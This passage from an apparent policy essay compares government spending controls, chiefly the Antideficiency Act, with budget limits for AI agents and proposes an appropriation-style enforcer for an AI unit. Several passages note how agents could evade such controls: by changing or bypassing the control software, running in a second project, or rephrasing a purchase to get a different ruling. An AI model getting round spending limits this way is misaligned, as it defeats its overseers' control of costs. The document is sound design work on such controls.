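The Treasury limits such commitments by setting how much a department may approve without Treasury consent. In April 2026 it issued new letters setting these limits as part of its *Reforms to the spending control and accountability framework* (2026), which aim partly to speed up decisions. As with OMB's apportionments, the executive sets these limits itself, and the Treasury can relax them without asking Parliament's auditor.

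## What an outside enforcer adds to an internal budget

Congress and Parliament usually pay for an overrun once the spender has made the commitment. An official who expects this has little reason to stay within the limit. Economists call the result a soft budget constraint. The term comes from János Kornai, a Hungarian economist who studied state-owned firms in socialist economies. Managers of these firms expected the state to cover any losses, so they spent much as if their budgets did not exist.

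Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, treats this as a problem of commitment. Before the year begins, the funder wants the spender to believe that no more money will come. But after an overrun, paying may do less harm than refusing, and the spender can foresee this. Pettersson-Lidbom tested the idea on Swedish local governments. Between 1974 and 1992, the central government made 1,697 bailouts to 286 of them, or about six each. He estimated that a local government increases its debt by more than 20% on average when it goes from a hard to a soft budget constraint. The estimates depend on how researchers infer officials' expectations from past bailouts, since nobody can observe those expectations.

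### When an overrun pays

Suppose the River Survey has used up its grant and its director wants another $10 million of gauges. If the director signs the contract and Congress later provides the money, the director values the result as much as $6 million of ordinary funding. If Congress refuses, the Survey must cut other work to pay the supplier, and the director counts this as a loss of $4 million. With p as the chance of rescue, the director's expected gain in millions of dollars is:

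6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4

The director expects to gain by overrunning whenever the chance of rescue is above 40%. At 30% the director expects to lose $1 million, and at 90% to gain $5 million.

An outside enforcer can raise this threshold with a personal penalty, which the director suffers whether or not Congress pays. It can also attach a price to the rescue, such as a smaller grant next year. If B is the benefit of a rescued overrun, C the loss from an unrescued one, F the expected penalty and K the price of rescue, overrunning pays when:

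p > (C + F) / (B + C − K)

| Expected penalty (F) | Price of rescue (K) | Overrunning pays if the chance of rescue is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% |
| $1 million | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | $2 million | 50% |
| $1 million | $2 million | 62.5% |
| $6 million | 0 | 100% |

The expected penalty, F, is usually much smaller than the penalty itself. If the director considers the penalty as bad as losing $3 million, but has only a one in three chance of suffering it, F is $1 million.

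Signing the contract also raises p, the chance that Congress will find the money. A supplier who has delivered the gauges can probably enforce the debt, so p is then close to 100%, and only a very large penalty or price would have made the overrun a bad bargain.

With a purely internal budget, a director who breaks the limit can raise it afterward, so the overspending is certain to be covered. The director also decides whether there will be a penalty.

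The calculation applies only to deliberate overruns. Agencies described nearly all the violations in Candreva's study as unintentional, and an official who has lost track of spending isn't weighing the chance of rescue. Better records would do more to prevent that official's overruns than a larger penalty would.

### Five things that can come from outside

External enforcement can provide a limit that the spender cannot change, a record that it must disclose, an independently appointed interpreter of the rules, consequences for named people, and tougher terms for any rescue. Each of these has worked in some of the American and British cases and failed in others.

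The shutdown that began in October 2025 is good evidence for the value of a limit that the spender cannot change. Agencies without an appropriation had to stop much of their ordinary work, and no agency head could end the shutdown by approving a new budget. Agencies that set their own limits would probably have relaxed them much sooner. But during the same shutdown, the White House planned to pay troops from a research balance, relying on its own interpretation of what that money could cover. An outside limit also doesn't ensure that the spender tracks its spending. Nobody in the National Guard could raise its appropriation, but its units could still award bonuses without knowing the total.

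A duty to disclose matters most when the spender has no other reason to publish. The Export-Import Bank had paid out nothing on its Mozambique loan and blamed nobody for the violation, so it probably would not have written to Congress if the Act had not required it. Even so, the report took more than five years. The Energy Department did worse. It left GAO's questions unanswered, so GAO could make only a conditional finding. A duty to disclose needs some penalty for silence, such as the qualified audit opinion that Britain's Ministry of Defence received.

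An outside interpreter can correct a reading that suits the agency. The housing department's staff had assumed that replacement furniture was exempt from the $5,000 rule, and the department accepted GAO's view that it was not. The Farm Service Agency rewrote its shutdown plan after GAO rejected its reason for recalling staff. But the Internal Revenue Service processed tax payments again in 2025 despite GAO's earlier decision. OMB now tells agencies they do not have to report a violation just because GAO has found one. GAO's independence makes its reading more credible, but an agency can still act on a different one.

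The best support for holding a named person accountable comes from the British health department. Its accounting officer refused to approve a pay award that would exceed the department's limit, so the minister had to take responsibility in writing. The government made the award anyway. In the American record, a third of the people responsible had left their agencies before the formal report, and nearly all of them faced no action. The official responsible for the Guard's overruns received verbal counselling. In the River Survey example, F would be small for such people unless they greatly feared damage to their reputations.

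There is little evidence that an outside enforcer attaches a heavier penalty to rescuing an overspender. Congress cut the budget of the White House science office by about a third after the office ignored a ban on projects with China. The office had broken a spending condition and did not need a rescue, so the case is only indirect evidence. British Excess Votes count against the idea, because the House of Commons approves them without debate if its committee has no objection. Legislatures have a practical reason to keep the penalty light, since a cut to the next grant falls mainly on the programme and the people it serves, and the official who caused the overrun may have moved on.

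### State budget rules and the courts that enforce them

Comparing American states can show how similar limits work under different enforcers. Every state except Vermont has a rule that restricts deficits in its general fund, the account that pays for most ordinary operations. Some rules require only that the budget balance on paper when the year begins, while others require the state to finish the year in balance. In many states the supreme court enforces the rule, but the states choose their judges in different ways.

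Bohn and Inman (1996), in *Balanced Budget Rules and Public Deficits*, analysed budget data from 47 states for 1970 to 1991. They found a significant improvement in the general fund balance when a rule applied at the end of the year, was part of the state constitution, and was enforced by an independently elected supreme court. They found no significant effect from rules that applied only at the start of the year, year-end rules in ordinary statutes, or constitutional year-end rules enforced by a politically appointed court.

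Inman (1996), in *Do Balanced Budget Rules Work?*, used American evidence to assess Europe's planned rules for countries sharing a currency. *Balanced Budget Rules Work Only if Strictly Interpreted and Enforced* (1997), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of that paper, reports that a rule against carrying a deficit into the next year improved a state's balance by an average of $100 per resident, or about 6% of the average state budget of $1,700 per resident. The chance of ending a year in deficit fell from one in four to one in ten.

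States achieved almost all of this by restraining spending rather than raising taxes. Of each $100, about $80 went into a reserve for bad years, $15 repaid short-term debt and $5 paid for new capital investment.

The effect was much larger in states with elected courts. Of the 36 states where a supreme court enforced a no-carryover rule, 21 elected the court directly, and in 15 the legislature or governor appointed it. Balances were $96 per resident worse in the states with appointed courts. If the $100 is a simple average across these 36 states, the rule improved balances by about $140 per resident under an elected court and $44 under an appointed one. Putting the rule in the constitution rather than a statute improved balances by another $55, although NBER calls this estimate more tentative.

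A statute may be weaker in the states because the legislature that wants to spend can also amend it. Federal agencies cannot amend the Antideficiency Act, so even an ordinary statute is an outside limit for them. The appointed courts are a closer parallel to the Act's enforcement because the President appoints the leaders of the Justice Department, which interprets the Act for the executive branch and decides whether to prosecute.

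The comparison is weakened by the possibility that voters who dislike public debt both support strict budget rules and prefer to elect their judges. Their states would then have smaller deficits even if the courts did nothing. Elected judges also depend on the voters who pay the taxes, so the result is evidence for independence from the legislature and governor, but weaker evidence for a judge who answers to nobody.

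### Later evidence on budget rules

Other research from the period supports the view that strict rules matter, but gives less reason to credit the courts. Poterba's *State Responses to Fiscal Crises* found that states with stricter rules corrected their deficits faster in the late 1980s, when regional downturns and rising spending demands produced large deficits. *Budget Institutions and Fiscal Policy in the U.S. States* reviews the evidence and reaches a similar conclusion, but notes that state rules typically lack formal enforcement mechanisms. The rules also tend to cover only part of the budget and often permit short-term borrowing. The possibility of a lawsuit may be enough to influence a legislature, or the rules may work mainly because politicians fear bad publicity if they break them.

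States may also move a deficit somewhere the rule does not cover. Bohn and Inman found little evidence of this, and Inman suggested that the other accounts usually had their own balance rules. *The behavior of U.S. states' debts and deficits* discusses two later studies that give more reason to doubt the rules. Sørensen, Wu and Yosha found in 2001 that states could systematically smooth out shocks to income, which suggests that the rules did not bind them much. Chaney, Copley and Stone found in 2002 that states under budget stress underfunded their pensions. A Federal Reserve Board analysis found that budget rules are associated with different levels of state debt, but that local governments may offset part of the restriction.

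*Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) combined 30 studies of numerical budget rules. Taken at face value, the studies indicated that rules restrain governments, but the result became much weaker once the analysis allowed for the possibility that already cautious governments adopt rules. It also found evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies are more likely to be published if they find an effect.

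Potrafke (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of Fiscal Rules*, is more favourable. His survey of research on national, regional and local governments concludes that fiscal rules reduce deficits, public spending and borrowing costs. He finds no sign that they reduce public investment, but calls for more research on creative accounting.

Strict rules probably restrain spending somewhat, though the $100 estimate may be too high. The $96 gap between courts is even less certain because it comes from comparing only 36 states.

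### Italian auditors whom mayors no longer choose

A reform in Italy gives better evidence on who should check the accounts. Italian municipalities must have professional auditors review and approve their financial statements. Mayors used to choose these auditors, but a law of August 2011 required a random draw instead. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so mayors could not control the timing.

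Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared municipalities that had already switched to randomly assigned auditors with those that had yet to switch. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, less than 1% lived there and 1% shared a surname. With a randomly assigned auditor, municipalities increased their net budget surplus by 8% and their spending on debt repayment by 9%. The improvement began as soon as the new auditor arrived and lasted throughout the term.

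Several of her results suggest that independence caused at least part of the change. The effects were larger where the previous auditor was a local resident, and where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. They were also larger where the last auditor under the old system was in a first term, and so had more reason to please the mayor in the hope of being reappointed.

The reform also influenced municipalities that had not yet switched auditors. Those near a municipality with a new auditor improved about 60% as much as the municipalities that had switched. Their mayors may have expected stricter checks soon and started to prepare.

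Unlike GAO, the Italian auditors advised on the budget throughout the year, so they could influence a decision before it was final. The municipalities improved their balances by collecting over 20% more property tax, without cutting spending. An agency with a fixed grant usually cannot raise its own revenue.

Vannutelli also found larger effects when auditors had more expertise, so an independent auditor who knows little about municipal accounts may be a poor substitute for a well-informed insider. In December 2019, large municipalities regained the power to choose the head of their audit committee. This partial reversal of the reform shows that limits on a spender's influence over its auditor are open to negotiation.

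### How much of the work happens inside

The first argument for internal control is that insiders are present when money is committed. In five of the largest or best-documented cases, the outside body learned of the commitment too late to stop it or had no power to stop it.

| Case | Who set the limit | Who could have stopped the commitment | Formal report to the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Guard bonuses | Congress | Guard headquarters, by suspending new bonuses | More than three years after the first overrun |
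| Agriculture Department reimbursements | OMB | The department's finance office | More than six years after the violations began |
| Mozambique loan | OMB | The Export-Import Bank's staff and board | More than five years later |
| Recall of farm agency staff | Congress | The department's officials and lawyers | Almost six years later |
| British health workers' pay | Parliament | The minister | 11 months after the year ended |

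Agency staff and their superiors also found most of the violations whose discovery Candreva could trace, while GAO found only 5%. He compares this with research showing that companies with an internal audit function are more likely to detect fraud and report it themselves, and that employees report more when they think the procedures are fair and fear retaliation less. A harsh outside penalty could therefore make violations harder to find. If the penalty for the River Survey's director rises from $3 million to $6 million, but the chance of suffering it falls from one in three to one in six, the expected penalty is still $1 million.

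These facts are a good argument for spending money on accountants and budget staff. They are weaker evidence that an agency could manage without outside enforcement, because all these employees worked under the Act. They had to report what they found, and their superiors could not lawfully conceal it. Nineteenth-century agencies also had clerks who kept accounts, but routinely overran their appropriations. The offices inside the Agriculture Department that should have noticed its missing apportionments were breaking the same rule.

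Outside limits also create problems. The River Survey had $1 million left on 30 September and could no longer use it for new work the next day. A director who foresees this has a reason to buy something of little value on 29 September. An internal budget could let the Survey keep the money for a better purpose in October. Candreva linked 25 violations to year-end decisions and seven to shutdowns or temporary appropriations, together about 14% of his total. Some of those errors might not have happened under a limit with no fixed end date.

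The outside body may also fail to do its part. If Congress doesn't pass appropriations on time, an agency may have to close even if it has managed its money well. When Candreva wrote in 2019, Congress had enacted all its annual appropriations on time in only four years since the 1974 budget reform, most recently in 1997.

An agency can stay within its ceiling and still spend money improperly. About 24% of payments under the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, were improper according to the 2017 federal data that Candreva cites. For one programme that pays veterans' travel costs, the rate was 25%. An outside enforcer that checks only totals would miss these errors, and staff who know the programme may be better able to find them.

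A legislature can also forgive an overrun, and it may want to, because members of Congress can blame the agency for overspending and still take credit for the programme that the extra money keeps open. Sweden's central government was separate from the local governments it funded, but its repeated bailouts made their budget limits less binding. Outside control makes a budget limit more binding only if the outside body can bear the consequences of refusing more money, or can penalise the overrun while paying the debt.

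### An internal budget with a law behind it

The Antideficiency Act combines internal and external control. Under section 1514 an agency writes its own spending controls, subject to OMB's approval, and section 1517 makes it unlawful to breach them. The agency uses its own knowledge to set the limits, but it cannot treat a breach as an internal matter.

Suppose the manager of the River Survey's field stations wants to commit $500,000 more than the stations' allotment. Under an ordinary internal budget, the manager might sign the contract and then ask the director to cover the excess. The director needs the stations and has money at headquarters, so the director will very likely agree. The manager therefore faces a soft budget constraint, even if the Survey as a whole never exceeds its grant.

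Under section 1517 the director can still cover the overspending afterwards, but must report the violation to the President and Congress and name the person responsible. The director cannot lawfully waive the report to protect a useful colleague. The report must also assess the Survey's controls, which gives the director a reason to enforce the allotment before anyone exceeds it. A manager who needs more money can ask for a larger allotment before overspending, so the rule still allows the Survey to respond to a flood.

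The same arrangement can apply to a single project. Candreva gives the example of an official who commits more money to a project than the agency's regulations permit. He also found that many breaches of section 1517 began with another mistake. About 73 of the 228 violations fell under that section, but he traced only 41 to an agency overspending its apportionment. For instance, an agency might charge the wrong account and find too late that the right one could not cover the cost.

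Because every breach requires a formal report, an agency has a reason to set fewer and looser limits. If the River Survey's director had given the whole $30 million for the first quarter to a single office, the field stations' extra $500,000 would not have broken any rule. The Survey would not have had to report it, but the director would have had less control over the money. OMB's approval of the regulations is the main outside check on how an agency sets its limits.

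## Who enforces spending limits on AI agents today

An organisation that runs AI agents usually sets and enforces their spending limits itself. If spending exceeds a limit, the organisation normally decides what consequences follow, if any, unless it is a public body.

Suppose the River Survey gives an AI unit $10,000 a month to analyse its data. The unit's agents use a commercial model whose provider charges by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes.

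The simplest way to limit an AI agent's spending is to instruct it to stop at a set amount, such as $10,000, but this fails if the agent miscounts or ignores the instruction. The software that runs the agent can also add up the cost of each request and block the next one when the money runs out. This is more reliable, though an agent that can change or bypass the software can still overspend.

The Survey can also set a limit in its account with the provider, and the provider may impose one of its own. If the agents buy things by card, the card issuer can decline a charge above the card's limit. The Survey could sign a mandate stating what the agents may buy and at what price, and the seller or card issuer would check the mandate before accepting a payment. A law can forbid exceeding a limit, as the Antideficiency Act does, but someone still has to block requests that would exceed it.

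### Budgets that only send an alert

A "budget" in an account's settings may be only a warning. OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a guide for customers who connect their own software to its models, describes a spend alert and a hard limit. The alert sends a notification, but requests continue. With a hard limit, further requests fail until the next month begins or someone with permission to manage the relevant settings raises or removes the limit.

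OpenAI also assigns each customer a monthly usage limit, which the customer can raise only with OpenAI's approval.

A provider can change how its limits work. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer reported that OpenAI had turned hard project limits into notifications and that its support staff had confirmed the change. This is one customer's account, but a post in another thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, appears to quote earlier OpenAI documentation stating that project budgets were not hard caps. OpenAI now offers hard limits, but a customer who relies on one should check periodically that it still stops requests.

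Google's ordinary cloud budgets also only send alerts, according to Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts*. On 27 July 2026, Google began a public preview of spend caps, which do stop use, according to 武井's *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*, a post on the blog of a Japanese reseller of Google's services.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that each spending cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month. When spending passes the cap, Google pauses new requests to that service. Other services and projects keep running, so agents with access to a second project could continue there.

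A cap also doesn't switch off servers or storage that the customer is already renting. If an agent rents a $50-a-day server and the cap takes effect on the 10th, the server will cost another $1,000 by the 30th. The cap counts use as it happens, so it can miss a commitment to future spending, much as the British cash check misses a contract for next summer.

Anyone with the right permission on the project itself can lift a Google cap. If an organisation gives this permission to the team running the agents, the team can lift its own limit, as if the manager of the River Survey's field stations could raise the stations' allotment. Once someone lifts a cap, it won't take effect again that month unless someone also sets a higher amount. Moving the project to another billing account removes the cap.

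Some services let an organisation set limits at several levels. Kimchi has budgets for users, teams and the whole organisation. An individual's budget can exceed the organisation's default cap but not its hard cap. An administrator can therefore raise one person's budget without raising the organisation's total, just as the River Survey's director can move money between offices within OMB's apportionment.

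### How far spending can pass a hard limit

A hard limit takes effect only after the provider has counted the spending. OpenAI warns that recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit because the stop is not instantaneous. At Google Cloud, actual costs usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer, so Google triggers most caps using faster estimates based on list prices. The customer still pays for any spending over the limit and for requests already running.

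These estimates ignore discounts, so a customer who gets 20% off may have spent only $8,000 when a $10,000 cap takes effect.

A customer can instead write software that shuts services down when a budget notice arrives. Google warns that the notices arrive late and that this method doesn't guarantee spending will stay within the budget, according to a reply quoting the warning in *How to trigger GCP budget alerts on daily basis*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

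The possible overshoot depends on how fast the agents spend and how long the provider takes to stop them. If r is the highest rate of spending and d is the delay, the overshoot can reach r × d, plus the cost of requests already running. To stay within a true limit of L, the organisation should set the cap no higher than:

L − r × d

Suppose the River Survey's agents spend $100 an hour and the delay is five hours. They could overshoot the cap by $500, so the Survey should set it at $9,500. But if the agents start 20 times as many tasks at once, they will spend $2,000 an hour and could overshoot by $10,000. The month's bill could then reach $19,500, almost twice the grant, even though the cap took effect as designed.

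Limiting the speed of spending reduces this risk. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* describes rate limits, which restrict how many requests or tokens a project can use over time. They serve a similar purpose to OMB's apportionments. If a rate limit had held the agents to $200 an hour, the overshoot could not have exceeded $1,000.

### Who controls each limit, and who profits from raising it

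Whether a limit counts as external depends on whose spending it restricts. A hard limit in the River Survey's account is external to the agents if they cannot change the settings, but it is an internal budget for the Survey's managers, who can raise it whenever they like.

| Where the limit sits | Who can raise it | For the agents | For the organisation | Who gains from a higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
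| Instructions | The organisation's staff | Internal, because the agents police it | Internal | The organisation's users and the provider |
| Software that runs the agents | Staff, and any agent that can change the software | External only if the agents cannot change or avoid it | Internal | The organisation's users and the provider |
| Hard limit in the provider account | Staff with permission over the settings | External if the agents lack that permission | Internal | The organisation's users and the provider |
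| Usage limit assigned by the provider | The provider | External | External | The organisation's users and the provider |
| Card limit | The card issuer | External | External | Sellers, and usually the issuer |
| Appropriation | Congress | External | External | The agency and its suppliers |

A model provider can refuse a request before it adds to the bill, which GAO cannot do. But the provider sells more when a customer raises the limit, whereas GAO earns nothing from an agency's extra spending. The provider therefore has little commercial reason to object to a higher limit unless it doubts that the customer will pay.

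A provider's interest in higher use can extend beyond the size of the limit to how its agents work. An October 2026 opinion article, FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results*, points out that a seller paid by the token earns more when answers are longer or agents repeat steps. This incentive isn't evidence that any provider has made its agents wasteful.

### The Army's unlimited tokens

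In May 2026 the US Army's Chief Information Officer offered staff unlimited tokens on Ask Sage, a platform that gives them access to several companies' models. By mid-June staff had used up the shared pool and the Army had brought back limits, according to an internal email quoted in IBTimes UK's *US Army Reimposes AI Limits Weeks After Burning Through 'Unlimited' Token Pool*. TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* reports that Wired verified the email.

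The pool reportedly held 100 million tokens for the year. Each user had a monthly allowance of at least 200,000 tokens and automatically received more after using it up. At the minimum allowance, 500 people could have emptied the pool in a month without any top-ups. Staff who used the platform little received reminders to use it.

The individual allowances were soft budgets by design, because the system covered every overrun without anyone's approval. The shared pool was a firmer limit. According to the email, tokens were available again, but officials did not know whether the pool would be refilled after 1 October.

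Suhy (2026), the chief technology officer of Greystones Group, argues in *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one* that the department encouraged the overrun by treating heavy use as a sign of success. Suhy also objects that the limits, when they returned, applied equally to everyone, so staff supporting an important military programme lost as much access as those tidying up slides. A cap on the total keeps spending down, but someone still has to decide which work should stop first.

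Running out of tokens probably did not violate the Antideficiency Act. The Army had bought the tokens in advance, so using them created no new debt. The risk of a violation is greater when an agency pays per token after using the service, because each request can add to what the government owes.

### Metered AI and the Antideficiency Act

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from. Its *Special Item Number (SIN) 518210C Ordering Guide* (2022), which covers cloud services, reminds agencies that the Antideficiency Act requires them to obligate enough money to cover what they have agreed to buy. The guide states that it is guidance without legal authority. GSA now lists the same category of contract among its AI options, so the warning is relevant to AI services that agencies buy this way.

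Metered services make the rule awkward to follow. An agency may be unable to pay the bill if it obligates too little, but obligating enough for the highest possible use ties up money it may need elsewhere. GSA suggests dividing the expected use into optional parts of the contract and obligating money for each part only when the agency activates it. It also suggests a not-to-exceed price for each part and says many pricing models require continuous monitoring of use and available funds.

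*Buying by the drink*, a Federal News Network commentary, welcomes these procedures but calls them a "Band-Aid" because the agency must still obligate enough money at the start to cover its anticipated needs. It blames the Antideficiency Act for restricting cloud buyers. The Act does inconvenience them, but that results from its main purpose of preventing coercive deficiencies.

Suppose the River Survey allots $120,000 to one office for a year of metered AI use and sets a hard limit of $10,000 a month with the provider. If the agents overshoot the limit by $500 every month, the bill for the year will be $126,000. Unless the contract caps the price or the director has increased the allotment in time, the extra $6,000 violates the Act, and the Survey must report it to Congress even though the provider's stop worked every month. The Survey should have set the monthly limit at $9,500 to leave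 room for the overshoot.

This risk is growing as agencies move from flat prices to metered ones, because extra use increases the bill only when use is metered. According to FedScoop, agencies began buying ChatGPT by the token in October 2026, under an agreement that replaced a charge of $1 per agency. GSA lists a 50% discount on OpenAI's tokens until December 2028 and a 40% discount on Anthropic's until January 2029. It still lists a flat price for Google's Gemini for Government, at 47 cents per agency until February 2027.

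GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, said in November 2026 that agencies were beginning to cap tokens, as private companies had done, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. According to crypto.news, GSA has also advised agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports. An agency that follows this advice sets its own internal budget.

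### Why agencies find metered bills hard to control

GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) found that officials at 17 of 24 agencies had trouble managing and reporting cloud costs. Commerce Department officials said costs were very uncertain in the first few years after a move to the cloud, particularly for essential systems they could not turn off, and that the agency might lack the money to cover an unexpected overrun. A hard limit is difficult to use on such a system because stopping a flood-warning service, for example, may put people in danger, but if the service keeps running past the limit, Congress may face a coercive deficiency.

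Officials at ten agencies also told GAO that federal purchasing rules had no suitable contract type for pay-as-you-go services. One Air Force cloud arrangement needed more than 400 line items. Dividing a contract this finely can give an agency more control over each use, but someone has to track every item.

Officials interviewed for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) said AI-related costs were hard to understand, which makes it harder to choose a sensible limit.

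Some agencies cannot use the spending cutoffs that cloud providers offer. Google Cloud excludes accounts held through resellers from its spend caps, and several agencies buy cloud services through resellers, partly for better discounts. An agency that buys Google's services this way needs another way to stop use, such as a limit in the reseller's system or in the agency's own software.

Better spending data can help control costs even without a hard limit. In a trial described by GAO, the Army collected cloud spending data in real time and switched off idle machines. One Army division reported $11.3 million in savings and a further $15.3 million in avoided costs. GAO recommended that GSA expand such practices across the government, but GSA disagreed.

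GAO left total cloud spending out of its report because the government's procurement records were not precise enough to calculate it. When an outside auditor cannot calculate the total from central records, it relies heavily on each agency's accounts to find an overrun.

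## Applying the appropriation rules to an AI unit

No published proposal appears to use the Antideficiency Act, or public budgeting in general, as a model for limiting AI agents, so the scheme below is an original adaptation. Researchers have tried some of its parts in experiments and simulations, but nobody has tested the whole scheme.

The closest proposals borrow from other areas of public law. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws on administrative law, which already deals with agencies that know more than their overseers and may want different things. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a legislature, executive and judiciary for AI agents. *AgentCity* (2026) also separates these powers, but the agents set their own budgets while humans set the rules for evaluating them. Under an appropriation, the spender cannot set the total, though it may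 have wide discretion over the work.

Suppose the River Survey gives an AI unit $120,000 a year to analyse river data and maintain the flood-warning database. The director sets the grant, as Congress does for an agency. An operating team runs the agents. An enforcer outside that team keeps the ledger, makes $30,000 available each quarter and must approve every commitment before the unit makes it. Money left over from one quarter stays available until the end of the year.

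### Refusing a $9,000 job

By mid-December the unit has paid $14,000 for model use and servers. It has also ordered $8,500 of satellite images but has not yet been billed for them, so its commitments total $22,500. One of its agents now asks to move the flood-warning database to a new system, which would cost $9,000.

| | If the limit counts commitments | If the limit counts only payments |
|---|---|---|
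| Available for the quarter | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Counted so far | $22,500 | $14,000 |
| Shown as free | $7,500 | $16,000 |
| Decision on the $9,000 job | Refuse | Allow |

The enforcer must refuse the job because it would bring the unit's bills for the quarter to $31,500, which is $1,500 more than the unit has. The annual grant still has $97,500 uncommitted, so the refusal may only delay the job. Another $30,000 becomes available in January, giving the unit $37,500 if it has committed nothing else. The team can also ask the director to release some of that money early, as long as it asks before the work starts.

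Approving a job has to reserve money as well as check the balance. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents, distinguishes between the two. A check rejects a job that is too large but reserves no money, so two agents could each see the same $7,500 free and each start a $5,000 job. A reservation deducts the maximum cost before the work begins and replaces it with the actual cost afterwards. If nobody can determine whether the work ran or what it used, the system charges the maximum.

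*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this principle to payments. Its ledger records a spending limit before the payment provider issues a means of paying up to that amount, such as a single-use virtual card. If the software fails between the two steps, the unit has less to spend than it should, but no card exists without a matching entry. The system never lowers an entry, because a merchant may charge the card late. This is safer than releasing the unused part, but a unit that often overestimates its costs would use up its grant in the ledger while much of the money remained unspent.

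Reserving funds is harder for model use, because the number of tokens a request uses is known only once it finishes, as *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out. The enforcer must therefore reserve the most that the request could cost. Khan (2026) built such a limit in *Token Budgets*, and its default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. At five times, the unit's $7,500 would cover only $1,500 of work at once, although the excess would be released as each request finished. Counting tokens more exactly beforehand brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each request. For some models, hidden reasoning is also billed but is not covered by the limit on output length, so even a cautious reservation can be too small.

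Existing technology can do all of this for ordinary purchases. Oracle's *Commitment Accounting*, a guide to its business software, describes how a company can check purchase orders as well as payments against a budget.

### A job that cannot stop halfway

Suppose the unit splits the database job into two stages after the refusal. The first costs $6,000, which fits within the $7,500, and the second costs $3,000. The first stage switches off the old database, and flood warnings will not work again until the second is complete. After the first stage, the unit has only $1,500 left, so the director must find another $1,500 or leave the towns along the river without warnings.

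This is a coercive deficiency, even though the unit has not yet committed more money than it was allowed. The Securities and Exchange Commission made a similar mistake when it funded a long lease one year at a time.

To prevent this, the enforcer should approve a stage only if the available money also covers the cost of getting from there to a safe stopping point:

commitments so far + cost of the next stage + cost of reaching a safe stop ≤ amount available

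If the unit can stop safely only at the end of the job, the total is $22,500 + $6,000 + $3,000 = $31,500, and the enforcer refuses the first stage. If the unit could restore the old database at any time for $1,000, the total would be $29,500. The enforcer could then approve the first stage and set aside the $1,000 only for that restoration.

Ciliberto and colleagues work out a continuous version for rented computers, which cost money until someone stops them. Let b be the bill so far, r the highest rate at which the running jobs can add to it, h the time needed to shut them down and B the budget. The control software must keep:

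b + r × h ≤ B

If the unit's servers cost up to $200 an hour and take three hours to stop safely, shutdown must begin while at least $600 is left. If the software checks the bill every two hours, it can let the servers keep running only if at least $1,000 is left. With ordinary computer limits, the system kills a process once it exceeds its limit, but *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that AI agents need enforcement that predicts their use and steps in before the money runs out.

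This depends on a good estimate of the cost of finishing, which the unit may be unable to provide. *BAGEN* (2026) tested five agents in four environments and found that leading models were consistently over-optimistic and kept working on tasks they were unlikely to complete. More capable agents were only somewhat better at judging their budgets. Stopping early would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs. The enforcer should compare the unit's estimate with the cost of similar jobs. If those jobs ran up to 30% over estimate, it should reserve $11,700 for the database move.

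Some estimates will still be too low, and the director will then have to pay. The extra money could come out of the next quarter's $30,000, with no new jobs until the operating team has explained the error. This would penalize the low estimate while keeping the flood warnings running.

### Purpose, expiry and help from outside

A purpose limit is easy to apply to a purchase of satellite images but hard to apply to model use, because an agent can use the same tokens to analyse a river or write advertising. The enforcer can approve a list of suppliers and services, but some requests need judgement, as they do at an agency. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert" to decide such questions, and this expert can be a particular model with a fixed prompt. The system records each answer, so an agent cannot keep repeating a question until it gets the answer it wants. An agent might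 still get a different answer by describing the purchase differently, so a person should probably decide the expensive cases.

**Expiry.** The unit's permission to start new work ends on 30 September, as an agency's does. A server that keeps running into October is a new commitment, so the enforcer must have it shut down or charge it to the next grant. The main benefit is that the director must decide every year whether the unit should continue, and a forgotten agent cannot run indefinitely. But expiry may encourage wasteful spending in September, as it does in agencies, if the team has told the agents to get as much done as possible.

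If the unit sells $2,000 of forecasts, the money goes to the Treasury, like the proceeds of the Survey's charts, and the unit's ceiling stays the same. *How to Count AIs* (2026) instead proposes giving AI agents legal entities whose resources would grow if the agents did well. That rewards useful work, but it lets a commercially successful unit accumulate resources beyond any limit its funder set.

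Donated computing power needs its own rule. Suppose a university offers the unit free use of servers worth $20,000 a quarter. The ledger would still show a $30,000 limit, but the unit could do two thirds more work than the director had approved. The unit should therefore need the director's consent to accept the offer, and the ledger should count computing time as well as dollars. This goes further than the ban on voluntary services, because the donation increases what the unit can do even if the university never sends a bill.

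The unit may not use another unit's money. If the mapping unit has $12,000 to spare, the director can lower the mapping unit's ceiling and raise this unit's before anyone commits the money. The rule also has to cover work, because the unit could ask the mapping unit's agents to do an analysis without being charged. The enforcer should charge such work to the unit that asked for it.

Unlike an agency in a shutdown, an AI unit should not decide what counts as an emergency. It can request emergency money, but someone else must grant it. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for AI agents, includes a similar step in which the model can request approval but only an approver chosen by the application can decide. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes charging approved exceptions to a separate, audited allocation, so that the ordinary limit never rises. The Survey could hold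 back $5,000 for flood forecasts and let its duty officer release it for 48 hours at a time. A vague category such as "urgent work" would probably grow, as the agencies' exceptions have.

### A person who answers for the unit

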